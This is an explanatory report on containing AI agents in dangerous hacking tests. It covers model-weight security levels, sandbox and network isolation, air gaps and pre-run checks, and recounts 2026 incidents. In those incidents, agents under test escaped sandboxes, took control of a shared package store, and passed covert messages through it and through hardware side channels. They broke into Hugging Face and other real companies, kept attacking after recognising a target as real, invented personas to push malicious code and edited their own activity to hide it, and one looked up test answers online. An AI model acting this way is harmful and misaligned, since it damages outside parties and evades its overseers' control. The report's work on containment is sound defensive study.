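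The software around the chip can have faults too. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 issues when it audited the enclave system that WhatsApp built for its AI features. Eight were serious and could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). WhatsApp's owner, Meta, has plenty of security engineers and the system still had these faults, so a small agency should expect to need an outside audit as well.

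Model size is a practical limit, because the largest models need many chips and the 2024 Gemini trial used only one. In their account of the trial, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between linked enclaves could leak information about a model, but they left the problem to future research.

An enclave that keeps secrets also won't necessarily restrain an agent. Nvidia's version does not cover flaws in the application or the security of the network outside the enclave, according to the company's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could halt a model that altered its own weights or sandbox, because the fingerprints would no longer match, but they didn't test this. The check might not stop an agent that attacked a stranger's server with tools it was allowed to use, since the agent wouldn't have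 to alter either one.

Checking the enclave's software doesn't prove that the developer uploaded the same model it plans to sell. To check this, the parties could record a fingerprint of the weight file during the test and compare it with the released model's.

### RAND's five security levels

Whoever holds the weights has to decide which kinds of thieves to guard against. A 2024 RAND report defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), based on interviews with 32 experts and a review of known attacks. Companies and governments now widely use these levels as a common scale.

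| Level | Attackers the site can probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or attacking without a specific target | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Access through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
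| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, secure enclaves, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND words SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet build such a system and that building one would probably require help from national security agencies.

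The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. The levels are therefore more useful for spotting missing precautions than for predicting whether a particular theft would succeed. They also cover only theft, not harm to outsiders.

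### How a limit on outbound traffic buys time

Hardware limits on output, which RAND introduces at SL4, work because weight files are so large. Frontier models take up terabytes of storage. A one-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits, and the time to copy it is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

- At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.
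- At one megabit (a million bits) per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

A thief could copy the model overnight over the faster connection, but would have to go unnoticed for three months over the slower one. If a device enforces the speed limit physically, an intruder who has taken over the software can't raise it.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely hamper legitimate work. These objections are stronger for a commercial service with millions of users than for a test site. A link of one megabit per second can carry roughly 20,000 words of plain English every second, which should be enough for the transcripts of a large test. Staff can move anything bigger on encrypted disks.

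The limit doesn't help if nobody is watching, and it doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a disk. A thief could also compress the weights to a quarter of their size, which would cut the slower copy to about 23 days. The limit doesn't protect small secrets either. A 10,000-word list of classified questions is about 60 kilobytes and would cross the slow connection in half a second. The commands for an attack on an outside server might take even less time.

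### How close anyone is to the highest level

In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stated that no AI company had reached SL3. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. If the report is right, the two companies can roughly hold off criminals and disloyal employees, but not the more capable state hackers.

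SL3 should be achievable. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that RAND expects an organization can introduce step by step within six to 12 months.

SL5 is much further off for a whole company. In March 2026, a nonprofit task force with members from AI companies, government and data center operators published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. The draft calls for a network with no outside connections and, within it, separate areas for the systems that handle weights, each with a physical limit on outbound traffic.

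Today's AI chips lack some of the protections the paper calls for, and manufacturers need years to add them. The paper also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a determined state. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and other things that take years to prepare, because a company can't add them quickly once it has a model worth that much protection.

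RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment of a narrower task, building an SL5 facility that would only run finished models. It says builders could start now with proven technology. Such a facility would have limited connections, fixed software and little physical access. Those restrictions would suit a test of written questions but would be inconvenient in a hacking test, where staff may want to change the tools between runs.

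Developers are reportedly near SL3, which weakens one argument for leaving the weights where they are, since a classified facility might protect its copy better than the developer protects the original. Delivering the weights to a more secure site can keep the added risk of theft small, but it doesn't reduce the existing risk, because a spy could still steal the original from the developer's servers.

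## Isolating the rooms, networks and machines

A slow outbound link can delay the theft of model weights, but an agent can attack an outside server by sending very little data. To contain an agent, a site needs several nested barriers, from the software environment where the agent's commands run out to the building and its staff.

### The sandbox

AISI's *Sandboxing* says that Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software, typically uses a container as the sandbox for an agent's commands. A container is a closed-off part of a computer with its own files and programs. Containers start quickly and use little memory, so testers can run thousands of them. They keep the agent away from everything else on the computer, such as the answer key or the program that grades the test.

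All the containers on a computer share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core can expose all of them. A virtual machine has its own operating system. An agent that takes control of that system still has to get past the software that runs the virtual machine, which is usually smaller than a full operating system and has fewer places to attack.

Virtual machines have flaws too. For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major virtualization and sandboxing product had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years. The rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that, in October 2026, OpenAI said agents it had told to attack its defenses had found ways out of virtual machines. OpenAI reported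 the flaws and fixed them, but a planner should assume that an agent may get out of its sandbox.

### The host computer

The host is the physical computer that runs the sandboxes. If an agent escapes its sandbox, how much further it can go depends largely on the host. A host with up-to-date software, no stored passwords and no authority over other machines gives it little to use.

One of OpenAI's host machines failed to contain the company's agents on July 19, 2026, during the incident in which they also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. The host's operating system had a publicly known flaw, according to OpenAI's technical report. An alert that day prompted OpenAI to investigate, and it then reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised.

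Sandboxes on one host also share its processor and disks. *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that agents in separate virtual machines exchanged data through shared hardware during OpenAI's attack tests. Most of these channels were slow, and in most of the tests staff had told the agents where to look or how to communicate. Even so, two tests that must not share information should run on separate hosts.

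### The internal network and its shared services

A site's internal network connects the hosts to each other and to supporting computers. Staff can divide it into sections so that a test machine can't contact the office network, other tests or the systems that administer the site. An agent that takes over a host can then attack only the machines in its own section. The division doesn't protect those machines, and it is weakest around services that every section uses.

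A software store is one such service. Agents often need to install software packages. OpenAI's research environment had an internal server that kept copies of public packages so that the sandboxes didn't have to contact public websites. In some tests, agents could also view internet content through a centrally controlled web cache. The store limited where agents could get software, but the sandboxes could contact it and it could contact the internet, so a flaw in the store could connect the sandboxes to the internet.

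More than once in 2026, the store failed to keep agents off the internet. According to OpenAI, agents had used a flaw in it to get online by May 26. On July 5 the company took the store offline after finding that agents had gained administrator control of it. A rebuilt version replaced it the next day, but agents were reaching the internet again by July 8. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came 11 days later. The store also accepted files from separate tests, and agents had been using it since May to leave each other notes. OpenAI has since removed the store from that environment.

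Staff can copy the necessary packages into the sandbox before the run. If the agent has to choose packages as it works, the site can provide a read-only store with no outside connection and refill it between runs. Each test can have its own copy of the store, which stops agents from using it to communicate.

### The outer network boundary

Gateways and firewalls at the edge of the site's network control which traffic may enter or leave. They can still block an agent that has taken over its sandbox, its host and part of the internal network. But they can't make an approved destination harmless, because a website that accepts uploads, comments or even search queries lets an agent send information out as well as fetch it.

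The boundary also fails if an agent can change the rules that enforce it. During the July incident, agents set up connections that may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to traffic from the internet. The next day, OpenAI introduced controls to prevent such connections. Its new design includes further controls to stop a test or a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

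### The building and the staff

Locks, guards and rules about personal devices stop outsiders from connecting equipment to the test computers and staff from doing so by accident. They are less effective against authorised employees, including well-meaning ones who reconnect a machine to fix a fault.

A recent review at OpenAI used some of these precautions with visitors. METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, each sent a researcher to examine the company's monitoring system between July 21 and August 11, 2026. Staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Some companies fear that evaluators could take information to rivals, and these rules were designed to protect OpenAI's secrets, not to contain a model.

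Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) make a much stricter proposal in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They want a single international institution to develop all of the most advanced AI. Its facility would have biometric locks, video surveillance, patrols and computers with no outside connection. Scientists would undergo strict background checks and continuing checks on their private lives, and each would know only part of the work. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that concentrating research this way could slow it down. They also say researchers wouldn't all have to move to one place, but it would be hard to keep the computers isolated unless researchers elsewhere worked from secure sites on the same closed network.

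### Why "no direct internet access" is not enough

A sandbox with no direct internet access can still have a route to the internet through other machines. Suppose it can contact only a software store, a logging server and a login server, all inside the site. If the store can download from public websites, there is a route from the sandbox through the store to the internet. "No route to the internet" is a stricter condition that rules out indirect connections as well as direct ones.

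Limiting the store to approved packages stops an agent from using it to contact anything else, but only while the store's software works as intended. A model that is good at hacking may find a flaw that changes what the store does. An inspector should therefore map the site's connections on the assumption that the agent can take over any machine it can contact, then any machine that one can contact, and so on. The site has a route to the internet if any machine in this chain can connect to it.

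OpenAI's July tests met the weaker condition. According to OpenAI, the test environments had no direct internet access, but this was not enough because they could reach shared services and other systems that might lead outside.

OpenAI's later experience shows how hard the stronger condition is to meet. After July the company cut the number of connections but kept some for performance data, logging and logins. Its attacking agents then gained limited internet access through weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI responded with software fixes and tighter network restrictions. A planner could easily leave ordinary services like logging and logins off a list of internet connections.

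### How OpenAI rebuilt its research environment

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI blocked all outbound network access from its main research testing environment and required every job there to run in a small virtual machine. It then reviewed its research jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many jobs involving its new Astra models were still paused on August 18 because their environments did not yet meet the new standard.

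The technical report sets out the design that OpenAI was introducing:

1. Virtual-machine sandboxes. Risky or untrusted code from a model has to run in a virtual machine with restricted access to the host.
2. Two layers of network isolation. One set of controls operates at the sandbox and another, independent set at the level of the cluster, the large group of linked computers on which the tests run. Both limit which internal and external systems a test can contact.
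3. Approved destinations only. High-risk tests may not reach the internet directly or through another system. They may use only a store of saved web content, and only if the work requires it.
4. Hardened supporting services. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing any service that a test can still contact, so that it can't become a less protected way out.
5. Continuous automated testing. OpenAI is using its own models to look for flaws in the software, services and settings, and to check that the barriers hold.

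The design is meant to work even when parts of it fail. If an agent gets out of its virtual machine, the cluster's network controls should still stop it. In August, OpenAI said that no single compromise of a test or supporting service should be enough to give unauthorized access to the internet.

On September 20 a model nevertheless got outside the offline environment because a name-lookup service, which turns website names into network addresses, was misconfigured. OpenAI paused its frontier training and strengthened the design before resuming on October 1, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Many parts of a network may rely on name lookup, so a mistake there can weaken barriers that look separate on a diagram.

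OpenAI also built what it calls an "offline world", a large collection of saved web pages on which agents can practice browsing and searching without touching a live site. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* presents this and large-scale attack testing as the basis of the company's approach to training and evaluation. OpenAI says that training and most evaluations don't need the live internet. If so, some hacking tests can be fairly realistic without it, although a saved page can't react to an agent as a real server would.

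The attack tests had three objectives: to reach the live internet, to cross an internal security boundary, and to communicate between isolated agents. In some tests, staff assumed that the inner barriers had already failed, leaving an agent outside its sandbox, beyond the monitors and in full control of its host. They then tested whether it could still reach the internet. This tests the outer boundary better than starting every agent in an intact sandbox, where a strong inner barrier can hide a weak outer one.

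OpenAI's agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding their activity from the monitors. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out routes that were difficult to use or that the monitors would have caught. The result also comes from OpenAI's models testing OpenAI's own site. The next model may find flaws that these agents missed, so testing has to continue as models improve.

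OpenAI says it has reserved substantial computing power for this purpose and uses the results when deciding whether frontier training and evaluation can go ahead. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November its virtual machines were behind network and cloud barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. The company said it had learned from the Hugging Face incident not to rely on sandboxing alone.

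### When several barriers fail together

The value of extra barriers depends on whether they fail separately. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers.

If a site has three barriers that each fail once in 100 runs, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same run is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a shared fault, such as a stolen administrator password that works on all three, defeats every barrier once in 1,000 runs. If *s* is the chance of the shared fault and *p* is the chance that each barrier fails for its own reasons, the chance of total failure is:

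*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*³ = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001

The true chance of total failure per run is about one in 1,000, roughly 1,000 times the first estimate. Over 1,000 runs, this raises the chance of at least one total failure from about 0.1% to about 63%.

Making each barrier ten times less likely to fail independently of the others would still leave the chance of total failure at about one in 1,000, because the shared fault would be just as likely. Adding a fourth barrier would make almost no difference either if the same fault defeated it. But if the shared fault didn't affect the fourth barrier, and that barrier failed once in 100 runs, the chance of total failure would fall to about one in 100,000.

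Barriers at a test site can share a fault. Two firewalls may come from the same manufacturer, use the same password or take their settings from the same file. One technician may configure all the barriers and make the same mistake in each. A flaw in a popular tool can also affect several sites. The AI Security Institute says other government institutions have adopted Inspect and its sandboxing toolkit. This makes good tools more widely available, but a flaw in them could affect all of those institutions.

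The events of July led OpenAI to conclude, much as Babcock and colleagues had, that each security goal needs several overlapping but independent controls. A site could apply this advice by running its two network layers on different software, with separate passwords and administrators.

Real agents also differ from the calculation in ways that could make the odds worse. The formula treats each run as independent, but an agent may search for a weakness for hours, and agents that share what they find can make a failure much more likely in the next run. A site also cannot easily confirm a very low failure rate by counting successful runs. Even if failures were random, it would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, and about three million to be as confident that it is below one in a million.

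### What an air gap does and does not do

An air-gapped computer has no cable or radio link to the outside, so no software flaw or wrong setting can by itself give an agent a path to the internet. A fault that defeats several software barriers, such as firewalls, may leave the air gap intact. Security experts Alspach interviewed after the July incident thought that air-gapped sites might be essential for testing the models best at hacking.

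Agents behind an air gap can still tamper with the test, and those in neighboring sandboxes may be able to communicate with each other. Valuable systems may also be behind the same air gap. A classified network, for example, may have no internet connection but still link many computers that hold secrets. An agent that escaped its sandbox there could do serious damage without getting online. A dangerous hacking test should therefore have its own small network, even inside a classified building.

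The main objection to air-gapping is cost. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said air-gapping the company's data centers would require research teams to work at sites around the world, and questioned whether the extra security would justify the expense. The objection is strong for a company that trains models in many places at once, but weaker for a public agency that runs a few dangerous tests in one building, where the staff may already have to come in. The agency would still need the model's weights and enough chips to run it on site.

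OpenAI's design uses gateways, firewalls and approved connections, so it resembles an air gap but isn't one in Adler's sense. The connections make remote work easier, but the site's safety still depends on software and settings.

### How software and results cross an air gap

Every air-gapped site needs a way to bring in software and take out results. The simplest is to carry a disk by hand. Staff first download the software on a connected computer, check its fingerprint against the publisher's and scan it for malicious code. They then copy it to a new disk, record the transfer and have a second person approve it. A disk that has been inside should stay there or be destroyed, because a reused disk can carry data out.

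In 2008, an infected flash drive brought malicious software onto US military networks, including classified ones. The Pentagon responded by banning flash drives for more than a year. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, disclosed the breach in 2010.

A site that moves a lot of data can use a data diode, a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. An inward diode lets staff send in software updates, and nothing can return by the same link. An outward diode lets supervisors elsewhere read the logs as they arrive, and nobody can use the link to send commands to the agent. Either one is a network connection, so strictly speaking the site is no longer air-gapped. An outward diode also gives an agent a way to send data out, so the receiving computer should only store and display what it receives.

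Governments also use more complicated gateways, called cross-domain solutions, to move data between networks with different levels of classification. These check each file and block or rewrite anything that breaks the rules. They are better suited to regular traffic in a few simple formats than to a long transcript in which an agent has written code, because the working code they might block or rewrite may be what the test was meant to produce.

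Results are harder to check than software because the agent may have written part of them. The safest output is a short table of scores. If testers need transcripts, they can export them as plain text, which can't run as a program, and read them on a separate computer. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues suggested controlling how people view a system's output and adding random changes to it to destroy hidden messages. Random changes would ruin computer code or exact measurements, so they suit only outputs whose small details don't matter. If the test used classified questions, someone also has to check that the results don't reveal them.

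### What the rules for classified rooms require

The most detailed rules for secure rooms were written to protect state secrets. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 705 (2010) governs sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where people handle the most sensitive intelligence. A government official must accredit each room before anyone handles such intelligence there.

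The standards issued under the directive cover walls, doors, locks, alarms and soundproofing that keeps people outside from understanding a conversation. They also restrict phones and other portable electronics. Officials consider whether stray signals from the equipment could reveal what it is processing. People who work inside need the right clearance and a reason to see the information, and staff escort visitors who lack clearance.

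Even in an accredited room, an official has to authorize each computer system separately, after an assessment of the system's security controls. The assessment covers, for example, who can log in, which connections exist and what the system records. An agency with an accredited room may therefore still not be allowed to run a new model on the computers inside.

These rules would meet many of a test site's needs by requiring controlled entry, trained staff, checked equipment and an official who can refuse approval. But they are designed mainly to stop people from stealing or leaking information. They don't require a virtual machine around an AI agent, separate hosts for simultaneous tests or an attempt to break out before each run, so an agency that wants to test dangerous agents in a classified room has to add these requirements itself.

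The rules can also make containment harder. If the people who understand the model lack clearances, they can't enter freely to investigate strange behavior. An agency can reduce this problem by clearing a few of the developer's engineers well before the test.

### Checks before a run

An inspector needs evidence from the actual system, because a diagram shows only what staff intended. AI Engineer's *sandboxes and execution isolation*, a guide for software developers, pairs each claim about a sandbox with evidence to support it. For example, if staff claim that no network traffic can leave, they should produce a record of a test in which the system refused an outgoing connection. If they claim that memory or running time is limited, they should show what happened when a program tried to exceed the limit.

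*How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, a guide from the software company Aident AI, recommends confirming that forbidden connections fail and approved ones succeed. A failed connection alone is weak evidence of isolation, since the network may have been down. The guide also advises testers to check private internal addresses as well as the public internet, and to keep passwords for outside services out of the sandbox.

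The inspector should also ask how difficult each barrier would be to switch off. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a March 2026 draft of a scale for measuring this. A barrier scores 0 if nothing enforces it and 1 if a program can ignore it. It scores 2 if the program can't get around it from inside but an operator could change the settings, and 3 if the operating system enforces it permanently once it is on. It gets the top score, 4, if the isolation is built into the structure of the system. According to the article, few other standards grade a single sandbox this way.

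The scale would help an inspector compare sites, although its designers were still taking comments on it. Better sandbox settings would probably have helped in the July incident, but the agents also used previously unknown flaws, which a review of the settings would not have found. The article therefore goes too far in suggesting that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the incident completely.

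The table lists checks for each barrier. They combine the sources above with ordinary security practice and are not an official list.

| Barrier | What the inspector does | Reason to postpone the run |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Tries from inside to open a harmless marked file on the host and to exceed the limits on memory and time | The file opens or a limit fails |
| Host | Compares its software with current lists of known flaws; looks for stored passwords and files from earlier tests | A serious flaw remains unfixed, or old data is still there |
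| Internal network | Tries from the sandbox to contact the office network, other tests and administrative systems | Any of these connections succeeds |
| Shared services | Lists everything each service can contact; leaves a harmless file in one test and looks for it from another | A service offers an unapproved route outside, or the file appears in the second test |
| Outer boundary | Tries to contact an outside server under the inspector's control from the sandbox, the host and each service in turn | The server records a contact |
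| Air gap, if there is one | Traces the cables, looks for wireless parts and compares the disks on site with the transfer log | There is an unexplained link or disk |
| Building and staff | Compares the people present with the access list; asks staff how they would handle an unapproved device or a request to reconnect a machine | Someone lacks permission or doesn't know the rule |

The inspector should repeat the important checks shortly before the run. OpenAI warns that gaps can appear through human error or several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. After these checks, staff should leave the settings alone until the run ends. If they have to change something, they should stop the run and check again.

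These checks can find wrong settings and known flaws. To look for unknown flaws, the site also needs skilled people or agents to attack the barriers, including from a host they already control. These attack tests need containment too, and should run against a copy of the site that holds no real secrets, because an agent that finds a way out of the test site has actually escaped, even if staff told it to try.

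## How tests reached outside systems in 2026

Between January and July 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acted against real outside organizations during hacking tests. A model from the Chinese company Moonshot also got onto the internet during a test but did not attack anyone. Most of these cases became known only after July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Other organizations then began searching their own records.

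### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find a software flaw and write a working attack on it. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, and a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage. The internal software store was the barrier that failed, and agents exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

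OpenAI had several earlier warnings. On May 8, a training task pointed an agent to online files it could not open. The agent tried to get them through the store, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages this way and reaching the internet without permission.

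On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw agents using the store to leave messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff misjudged how serious this was and advised that the run didn't have to stop.

By then, agents had controlled the store for a day. Staff discovered this only after the agents' heavy use crashed the store on July 4. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the agents' message board or see why it mattered.

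Agents were back on the internet the next day. Several identified Hugging Face as a possible source of answers to their tasks. Between July 11 and 13 they broke in, using login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online and flaws in the company's systems. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, took full control of at least one underlying machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data to public pages. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

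The agents also stored files in a stranger's account at another online service and took over an application that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It published an account on July 16 and contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. Hugging Face staff analyzed the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, because the safeguards on American models hindered the work, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

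OpenAI's alert on July 19 was about agents attacking its internal systems. Staff linked the agents to Hugging Face on July 20, 12 days after the agents reached the internet, when they found Hugging Face passwords and keys in files the agents had saved. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 sections of the store that the agents had used for messages. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model.

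In late July, CTech carried a Reuters report that OpenAI's wider review had found further containment failures. One source described them as limited and said none of the agents were believed to have left OpenAI's network.

In September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had known about the posts for weeks without telling the public.

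### Anthropic's tests at Irregular

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its records of past hacking tests and stopped all new tests. Among 141,006 runs, it found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

All six were capture-the-flag exercises in an environment built by the contractor Irregular. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But after a misunderstanding between the two companies, the network setting left the machines online, and neither company noticed until the review.

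In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took passwords and keys and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four, it eventually identified the company as real in its written reasoning but continued the attack.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in the public repository that supplies most Python programs. Fifteen outside systems ran the software in the hour or so before the repository removed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used login details from that system to enter the company's database. Anthropic later concluded that all 15 systems probably belonged to security firms that install new software to inspect it. If so, the harm was much smaller than it would have been on ordinary users' computers.

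In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped after concluding in its reasoning that the company was real.

The earliest of these runs took place in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organizations by the time of its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

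Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how often Claude would attack outsiders if it had the chance, because the total includes every run that might have been online, not just those that were.

The first count was also too low. In August, Anthropic found transcripts that its search had missed, including a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic (2026) reports that the model did this after it could not abort its task. The intrusion had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe. These reviews brought the total to seven runs.

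The later account also describes more damage in the Opus 4.7 case, where the model deleted records as well as downloading user data in bulk.

### The same fault with other developers' models

Irregular's fault also affected tests of models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had exploited a basic flaw in a real website, found login details and used them to operate the site. The site had the same name as a fictional target. As of August 4, when OpenAI described the case, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

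Meta confirmed its case the next day. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service after Irregular mistakenly gave it internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the hacked company's internal systems. Irregular told Reuters that the problem was the same one Anthropic had already disclosed and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox.

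Google's model, Gemini, entered the systems of three companies in May during an exercise that again used a fictional company with a real company's name. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used exposed login details in the other two. Google says that Gemini did no damage and stopped in all three cases once it recognized that the companies were real.

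Irregular informed Google in late July, about two months after the tests. Google told the three companies and federal authorities but did not confirm the incidents publicly until September, after questions from The Wall Street Journal. Google compared the incidents to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security flaws and report them to the owner, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bug bounty invites the search and sets its limits, while these three companies had not agreed to any testing.

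Irregular said that Google's case was the "same issue" as the earlier ones and not a separate incident, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* (2026). The cases did share one isolation failure, a network fault that gave models from four developers access to the internet. But models from all four used that access to break into real systems, so the cases also include several separate instances of harmful model behavior.

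It is less clear who was to blame for the fault. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run. That fits Anthropic's account of a misunderstanding.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3

Frontier Security, an American startup, was testing Kimi K3's defensive skills in an environment the company had built with AISI's Inspect software. Neither AISI nor Moonshot ran the test. The first reports made the case sound more serious than it was, and Bloomberg's *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* described a breakout from an AISI sandbox.

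The failure was again in a network setting, which allowed some outbound connections, including to the code-sharing site GitHub. Frontier Security says it hadn't intended to give Kimi K3 internet access. The model downloaded the test's official files and searched them for answers. Frontier Security found the problem itself, and no outsider was harmed.

AISI called Frontier Security's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users are responsible for configuring Inspect (Ticong, 2026, *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*). The Next Web (2026) also attributed the open connection to a misconfiguration.

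Frontier Security's chief executive said the episode showed that Kimi K3 lacked the guardrails of other models. But a model looking up answers within its reach is weak evidence for that claim. American models in Irregular's tests behaved much worse with an open connection, although their developers had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The episode shows that a high score in a poorly isolated test environment may measure how well a model finds the answers online.

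### AISI's deliberately open test

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so its case involved no escape. The institute was comparing two simulated networks, one old and one new, in 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions against real people or systems.

In the most serious run, an agent powered by Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to persuade one of the project's volunteers to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also messaged real people and attached harmful files to some of the messages. The volunteer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment.

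AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects. It acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. This was the fastest response among the year's cases, but the agents had already been acting against outsiders for up to three days.

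Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in about nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). If the models were equally likely to misbehave and the runs were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

But the runs were not independent, because most of the actions were part of a single line of activity that one agent started and later agents continued by reusing what it left online. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent used a GitHub access key that another developer's agent had left in public. The difference between the models is therefore weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 runs, which could reflect less skill, more restraint or both.

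### Comparing the causes

The table compares the four test set-ups. The delay is the time from the first known outside activity to the discovery that a model under test was responsible.

| Test set-up | Why agents could reach the internet | Problems with the tasks | Delay | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own site | Unknown flaws in a shared service | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | 12 days | Hugging Face |
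| Irregular's environment (models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) | A setup error | In some runs, the agent could not reach its intended target | About two to seven months where the dates are public | Anthropic for its own cases; Irregular for Google's and OpenAI's |
| Frontier Security's environment (Kimi K3) | Network settings allowed some connections | None reported | No outsider affected | Frontier Security |
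| AISI's simulated networks | AISI allowed it | Some instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed | Up to three days | AISI |

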